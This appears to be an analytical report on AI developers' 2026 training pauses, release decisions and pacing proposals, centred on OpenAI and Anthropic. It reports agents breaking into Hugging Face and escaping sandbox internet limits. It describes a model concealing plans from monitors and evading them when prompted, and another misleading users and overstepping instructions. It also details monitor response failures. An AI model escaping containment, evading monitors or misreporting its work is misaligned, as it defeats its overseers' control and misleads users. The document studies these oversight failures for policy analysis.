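On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing well. OpenAI used the pause to make its research systems harder for a model to escape and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

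The announcement attributed the slowdown to the finding about Astra and to an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The finding cannot have prompted the two-week pause. If the pause was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, it began by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure.

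OpenAI said monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, so the figure doesn't apply to all the company's computing. If running the model took half of the computing in a training run (another invented number), monitoring would add 10 percent to the run's computing. In CSET's classification, the two lost weeks are a sunk cost, while monitoring is an installment cost that continues for as long as OpenAI keeps its commitment.

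This announcement also contained the most exact stopping condition of the year. If the monitoring system found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The condition does not specify what must happen before the activity can resume.

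OpenAI was much less exact about the largest run. It said the run would stay on hold while it assessed how its models behaved, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models act as their developers intend. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run restarted ten days later, on 28 August. In its post about the restart, OpenAI described new safety and security requirements for the training environment. It did not mention the evidence it had been waiting for, though it reported that Astra had tested as its best-aligned model so far.

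### From Critical to release in two days

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI had to use judgement to interpret the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attack skills, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws before. The company therefore built a second test from flaws that had become public more recently, and had experts try the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI did not argue that Astra fell short of the threshold, although it could have done so because the definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems.

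In the same announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards were good enough for release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the company first said it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

A Critical finding therefore delayed the model's public release only briefly, and the framework did not require a longer delay. Under the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it had some good evidence that they had. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the monitors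 read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

### The September pause

OpenAI's second training pause followed another containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Beijing news report, dates the announcement to 25 September and notes that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as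 normal.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's statement at length. Before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. These were the clearest terms it set for any of its pauses in 2026. An outsider with access could have checked whether the gap was closed, but OpenAI did not say how much red-teaming was enough or what results would be acceptable.

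The reason for this stop was also new, because OpenAI was responding to a false assumption in its safety case, the argument that the run was safe. OpenAI explained that the safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was the one that failed. Like Magic's rule about missing tests, a rule that stops work whenever such an assumption fails does not depend on predicting the next model's abilities. OpenAI's framework contains no such rule for stopping a training run.

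The incident also tested the procedures OpenAI had announced in August, and they did not work well. According to 千龙网, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human reviewer had it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and the staff were unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The August rule allowed them half an hour if the agent's conduct counted as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, as it seems to have done.

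OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers have structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines. Those in charge of training would also answer for safety in their performance reviews. The veto would make a run easier to stop, although only OpenAI employees would hold it.

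The guidelines also called for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have helped on 20 September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert quickly and the delay came afterwards. OpenAI addressed this kind of delay in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that stops work automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

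### The model OpenAI held back

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had launched less than four weeks earlier. It had been aiming for an October release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* summarises an interview that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. Jain said the new model sometimes misled users about what it had done, pressed on without asking them first, and used outside tools when that could be risky. However, it wrote better than the model already on sale and was less likely to avoid work.

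OpenAI treated this separately from the pause in training. The framework might have led to the same decision, because OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and a model that oversteps them weakens that argument. But Jain referred to a very high standard for safety and alignment, and the published accounts of the decision don't mention a threshold. That standard is also much harder to check than a capability threshold. Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra fell below it and GPT-6 Astra did not.

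Accounts differ on how final this stop was. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra without setting a new date. According to Digital Trends, the company hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. By November, OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so in practice customers faced a delay of some weeks.

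### How training resumed

OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For about three weeks, people who relied on the September statement could have believed that training was still on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's 11-day figure for the pause. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

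OpenAI had followed the terms it set. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut work down. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

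The word "trivially" allows for routes that take effort to exploit, as well as easy ones that the monitors would notice. That may be a reasonable standard, since no large computer system is free of flaws, but OpenAI stated it only after resuming. In September it had promised more testing without saying what result would count as a pass.

No outside body certified that OpenAI had met the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed the company's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

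### Which stops came from the framework?

| What stopped | What prompted it | Stated terms for resuming | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Unwanted behaviour during use | None announced beforehand | Limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | None announced beforehand | Over by 18 August, after two weeks |
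| Astra work that fell short of new controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Meeting the controls | Work returned piece by piece |
| The largest planned training run | The incident and the Astra finding | More evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | An agent reached the internet | Gap closed, more red-teaming done | Resumed on 1 October |
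| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Misleading users and overstepping instructions in tests | None | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |

Only the stop to non-compliant Astra work clearly follows from the framework, although the finding behind it also helped delay the largest run. The written triggers concern what a model can do, but the other stops followed from what models had done or from a failure in the company's own defences.

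OpenAI stopped several times when its policy did not require it to, which speaks well of its caution. But the framework did little to help outsiders predict when the company would stop. Someone who had read it in June 2026 could have predicted extra controls on Astra and very little else. If OpenAI had kept training through September, nobody could have accused it of breaking the framework. In terms of the credibility test, the penalty R for carrying on was small, and OpenAI stopped mainly because it saw a benefit, B, in stopping.

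The cost, C, was also modest. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and customers could use the existing models throughout. OpenAI credibly described "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, but the episodes are weak evidence of what the company would do if its safeguards needed another year of work.

### The promised rewrite

In August, OpenAI also promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release, saying the existing version was no longer broad enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) treated this promise as the main news. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. There is no sign that a revised version had appeared by early December, so Astra was classified as Critical and went on sale under the version that OpenAI had expected to replace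 by then.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has been announcing its new rules in blog posts. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes pausing training and holding back models as part of the company's normal approach when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". A model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but that requirement may not cover rules that appear only in blog posts.

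OpenAI has also written in this looser style about self-improving AI. Its 2025 framework defines Critical for this ability fairly precisely. One sign would be a model that produced an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. In a September 2026 blog post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". It added that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices, which would give people outside the company a say. But the post doesn't specify who "we" are or set a measurable trigger.

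### How others read the pauses

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated the August pause as OpenAI giving way in a contest with Anthropic, since Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Both companies were preparing to go public. If investors saw the pause as a loss of nerve, it hurt OpenAI beyond the two weeks of lost training, which would make it stronger evidence that the company was concerned.

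Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pause as a promise kept. "We always said we would take action", he wrote, if the company felt that its models' abilities were outpacing its work on safety and alignment. This promise is much broader than the written rule, because it has no threshold and leaves the company to judge when to act. It also specifies no action, so almost any response would have satisfied it, including one much weaker than the pause.

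Some reporters assumed that the published trigger had caused the pause. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's researchers had determined that Astra was a critical risk and that the company had responded with the two-week pause. OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical, and the pause had begun before it said so. Readers can easily make this mistake if they take a published condition to mean that the company will stop "only if" it is met.

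Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped the pause would lead to wider coordination. He told reporters that it was important to start building tools for such pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Fortune (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, regarded the company's conduct as a model for others. The strongest support for that view is that OpenAI published how long the September run had continued after the alert, which let critics compare its conduct with its own 30-minute rule.

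Some Chinese coverage was more doubtful, and questioned whether outsiders could tell a safety pause from a failed training run or marketing. In all three cases, the public sees a delay and the company's explanation. Calling a model too dangerous to train makes it sound impressive, and a model that misleads its users might have gone unreleased for commercial reasons anyway. OpenAI was also under political pressure when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on AI agents that escape control, and Florida's attorney general was already suing the company.

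Marketing is the less likely explanation for the September pause, because a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to reveal that its automatic stop had failed and its staff had been confused. A failed run is harder to rule out, because OpenAI released no training records showing how its runs were going before it stopped them. Altman also promised only limited openness. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, he said that other companies would decide whether to disclose the weaknesses OpenAI's agents had found in their systems.

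## Slowing down if others do: Anthropic's statements of June to November 2026

OpenAI stopped training runs on its own in 2026 and hoped that other developers would follow. Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge to pause alone, spent the second half of the year arguing that frontier developers should slow down together. A condition like "we will slow down if others do" is unusual because it depends on what rivals and governments do, which a company cannot test for in its own laboratory and may never be able to observe.

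### From an option to a plan

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable option to slow or pause frontier AI development. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models with little or no human involvement. Anthropic warned that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's later proposals.

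Having the option to pause does not oblige a developer to use it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, describes the June position as a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and that Anthropic would therefore never have to keep. That prediction may be right. But developers that wanted to slow down together would first need a way to check on one another, so it made sense to ask for one before anyone promised to slow down.

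In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. He wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have no power over training. Amodei thought tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, once models resembled nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

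On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatories by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its central argument was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

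The letter set no condition that would trigger a slowdown, and signing it did not commit anyone to act, for example by refusing to work on a training run. It did show each company that many of its own staff wanted a way to slow down, which made later promises on the subject slightly harder to break.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that Axios and others took to mean that the company had no need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk training for weeks. These positions are compatible because a company can pause a few risky runs while judging the rest of its work safe enough to continue. But anyone who had used the August report to predict Anthropic's actions would have been wrong. The public learned of this pause only after it had begun, as with OpenAI's first pause of the summer.

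Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

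1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

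Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei said some useful agreements among companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which critics saw as hypocritical. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The release did not break any promise Anthropic had made.

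### Two companies and an invented set of payoffs

Anthropic kept most of its plan conditional on others slowing down too, because slowing down alone can be worse than not slowing down at all. A simple game shows when a conditional promise is worth keeping. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer choosing.

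| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down. A company that slows alone gets nothing, because it loses its lead and the danger from its rival remains. Let p be the probability, in the company's opinion, that its rival will slow. Slowing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is the better choice only if

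4p ≥ 2 + p, so p ≥ 2/3.

A company that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing down will race, even though it would prefer that neither raced. The rival reasons the same way, so both can end up racing because each doubts the other will slow down.

The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will slow down. Suppose there are four, each independently 90 percent likely to slow down, and that one continuing to race is enough to defeat the purpose. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

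Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because a company that gets far enough ahead can keep the lead for good. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and slowing would be better only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company certain that its rival would slow would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

People who disagree about pacing often disagree about which of these games developers are playing. Amodei fears that a company racing ahead might lose control of what it built, which would make racing alone unattractive. President Trump dismissed Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI, wins", which makes sense only if winning alone is the best outcome.

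Public promises do little to raise p in either game, because a company that intends to race has reason to make them too. If its rival slows down, it gets 3 (or 5) instead of 2.

### What evaluators add

Reliable inspection changes both games. Suppose that each company would learn at once if the other were racing, and would then start racing too. Neither can race alone, so a company that races ends up with 2. A company that slows gets 4 if its rival also slows. If the rival races, the company starts racing too and ends up with 2. Slowing therefore never leaves a company worse off than racing, however little it trusts its rival.

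Inspection does not have to be perfect to deter racing. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, and let q be the chance that a rival that has slowed catches the racer before its lead becomes decisive. The racer then expects 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q, which is no better than the 4 from slowing once q reaches 1/3. A legal penalty that reduced the payoff from racing alone by more than 1 would also make slowing alongside a rival the better choice.

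This is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Unlike outsiders, they could see whether a training run had started, and they could tell others without relying on the company's account. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted his admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Appendix A of Anthropic's policy also makes its promises to delay depend on evidence about rivals, which evaluators at every company would supply.

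Evaluators at Anthropic alone can reassure OpenAI or Google that Anthropic has slowed down, but they can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI or Google is doing. OpenAI later made the same commitment, which helps, but the two commitments don't cover the rest of the industry.

The access has also been narrower than "employee-like" would mean. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up was probably due to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories mean well but have intellectual property to protect, which makes full access difficult and awkward. Some trade secrets could stay secret without harming a pacing agreement,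 because an evaluator verifying a slowdown mainly needs to know which runs are under way and which models the researchers are using.

Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, argues that most qualified evaluators come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic, and that some have had funding from people connected with it. The column exaggerates by treating the whole field as under Anthropic's control, but a rival asked to admit such evaluators could reasonably want a say in choosing them.

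### The law Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlined a federal law based on five principles and described what Anthropic had already done to follow them. Several headlines conflated the proposed law, which would bind every frontier developer, with the steps Anthropic had already begun, which bound only itself. Amodei called these steps first steps, "which we hope to formalize over time". Hot Air summarises the proposed law point by point, and Freedom Bunker lists most of Anthropic's steps.

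| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training or internal use of a new frontier model, as well as before release | Assessments before more powerful training runs, signed off by its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed bodies; power for the government to block training, internal use or release | Held back new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse |
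| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Admitted outside evaluators |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps build later ones | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safeguards | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks |

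In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a release, and five months later he wanted it to be able to stop training as well. This fits his worry about self-improvement, since a model can help build its successor before it is released. He also preferred thresholds, which the agency would write, to a cap on computing power. His proposal is a stronger stopping condition than any in the companies' own frameworks because someone outside the company would judge whether it had been met.

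Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Its effect grows as development speeds up. In another invented example, the next model takes 90 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. Without a wait, the first five models arrive by day 175 and all the rest before day 180. If every model had to be 60 days old before it could help build the next, at most about six generations a year could be built with help from the one before. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Anthropic's experiment therefore tests whether such a rule is workable, but it would do much less than a 60-day wait to slow a runaway process.

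Both waits exempt safety work, although the exemption in the law would probably be narrow. Somebody has to decide whether an experiment makes models safer or more capable, and many experiments do both. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge this but didn't say that anyone checks compliance with the 14 days.

In October, Politico reported on a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Department of Commerce could have sought to halt a model, by applying to a federal judge in Washington. It would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft had a precise trigger and an independent judge, but requiring an imminent risk set a very demanding standard of evidence. The draft would also have overridden some state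 laws, although a member of Anthropic's policy team soon said the company would revise that part.

In November, Amodei asked for a power to block dangerous models without waiting for an imminent risk, and wanted states to stay free to go further in most areas. His essay is the better policy, but a congressional staffer could fairly ask which document the company would fight for. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backed three named bills in the essay as ways to restrain China, but Tech Trenches found no bill or sponsor in it for the speed limit.

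### The steps Anthropic took at once

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from a very large dataset. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it moved staff from other work to do so. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

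Anthropic took this step alone, after months of explaining why slowing down had to be joint. In the game, slowing is a single choice, and a company that slows alone gets 0. In practice, a company can slow by a few weeks, which sets it back far less than giving up the race. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time.

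Amodei wrote that Anthropic would wait longer before resuming if it had not made enough progress on safety and security by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He did not say how progress would be measured, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough.

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay had happened, since nobody outside had seen the original date or would see training begin. The best evidence is in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public and five weeks before the news of 30 November. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights. This disclosure is more credible than the essay because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus.

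Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. Still, if the delay was a costly signal, Anthropic lost research time rather than stock market value.

News reports differed on how far Anthropic had also paused model releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* mentioned only "some model launches". The narrower description is more likely to be right, because Amodei rejected pausing AI development in the same essay, and Tech Trenches read the essay as saying that Anthropic would hold back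 the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improved. Three weeks earlier, the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. None of these accounts describes Anthropic withdrawing a model that customers already had.

### How rivals and governments replied

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him in September. Sam Altman supported him within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, backed the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but there was still no new law eleven weeks after the first essay.

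On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contained no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Like other non-binding statements, the endorsements are weak evidence that any of these companies would slow down. Letting evaluators in, as OpenAI had also promised to do, would be stronger evidence because it would make a later breach of a commitment easier to detect.

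The American government could have made pacing compulsory, but Trump refused. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, objected in September, asking why the companies needed permission from Washington to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. They did not need it for a short delay, as Anthropic proved two months later. A long delay is different because, as in the game, a company that slows alone may lose everything it hoped to protect.

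His other objection was that the November plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to keep out competitors. Testing, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that small developers, unlike very large ones, cannot absorb. Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in the essay, writing that his proposals applied entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air counters that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. If that figure is right, Sacks has a point about the draft, and Congress could fix the problem by raising the threshold. His objection does not address the reasons for slowing the largest developers.

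Another critic, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In June, Amodei had at least asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An outside judge solves the problem of a company assessing itself only if the judge is impartial.

Chinese officials and state media were hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said in response to the September essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made the criticism easy, because he wanted both cooperation with China on safety and continued limits on the chips it can buy. A country that is behind may also gain little from a joint slowdown that preserves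 the gap. If a joint slowdown were worth only 2 to China, the same as both countries racing, China would never gain by slowing down, however much it trusted the Americans. Chip controls might still slow China's progress, and the two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither is an agreement to slow down.

### Why not a general pause?

Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. They could slow down for some months and stay ahead. But if democracies paused for longer than their lead and China did not, an authoritarian government would be the first to have the most powerful AI, which it could use for mass surveillance or to command armies of drones that never refuse an order. Nobody yet knows how to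 verify that China has paused.

Amodei also considered the harm of waiting. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, each year of delay means a great many deaths, and those who want a pause have to weigh those deaths against the risk they hope to reduce.

His third argument is that researchers could now make good use of extra time. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks that one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce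 the danger. The models are also among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly. On this view, slowing down would provide most of the safety of a pause without giving up the lead or the benefits.

This is a strong case against a pause by one company or one country. It is weaker against a pause that every important developer joined and that inspectors could verify, because nobody would then fall behind. Researchers could also study current models during a pause. Amodei could answer, as his comparison with bacteria suggests, that they would learn too little about stronger ones, but that is a reason to resume eventually, not to reject any pause. Mowshowitz asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if all relevant parties took part. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and better verification could remove it. Otherwise, his support for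 coordination does not extend to an indefinite pause, even a fully verified one.

Amodei also gave as a reason for continuing his belief that it is possible to build AI safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike most of what Anthropic said about slowing down in 2026, this promise does not depend on anyone else. It is also among the vaguest stopping conditions that any developer has published. Anthropic would have to stop believing that safe AI is possible, and it could find that its latest model and the next one were dangerous but still believe that more work could make AI safe. Amodei mentioned no test result that would change the company's mind and no outsider who could tell it that the condition had been met. "Stop" could mean ending a training run, ending all frontier development or closing the company.

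The promise also seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's other reasons. If Anthropic decided that nobody could build AI safely, authoritarian states might still be trying, and the argument about the American lead implies that it would be dangerous to let them get there first. He did not explain why that argument would no longer apply. He may have meant the remark as a warning in Schelling's sense, since people who believed their product would escape all control would want to stop for their own sake. In that case the promise is sincere and easy to believe, but its value depends on whether the company would notice the danger. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei was confident that Anthropic could build AI safely, or of why he thought he would find out if it could not, and then stop.

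## Restricting access instead of stopping: limited release and withheld weights

Developers held back several models in 2026 while continuing to develop or use them. Anthropic gave its best hacking model only to selected organisations and kept another model for its own staff. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models, set conditions under which it would withhold their weights. A developer gives up much less by restricting a model than by halting, so promises to restrict are easier to believe. Restrictions also protect against less, because they address only dangers from the people they exclude.

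### Mythos Preview and the nine-week wait

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would limit Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The ability to find flaws can be used to repair software or break into it, so Anthropic wanted to give the people who maintain the software a head start.

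Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class eventually, but first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It did not specify how reliable the safeguards had to be, or name anyone outside the company who would judge them.

This restriction did not come from Anthropic's safety policy, as a footnote in the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model states. Under that policy, Anthropic had rated catastrophic risks from the model as low. Hacking is not among the policy's main categories of risk, an omission that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Nobody could have predicted the restriction from the policy alone, though readers of the press might have, because in March Fortune (2026) quoted a leaked draft in which Anthropic planned to start the release with cyber defenders.

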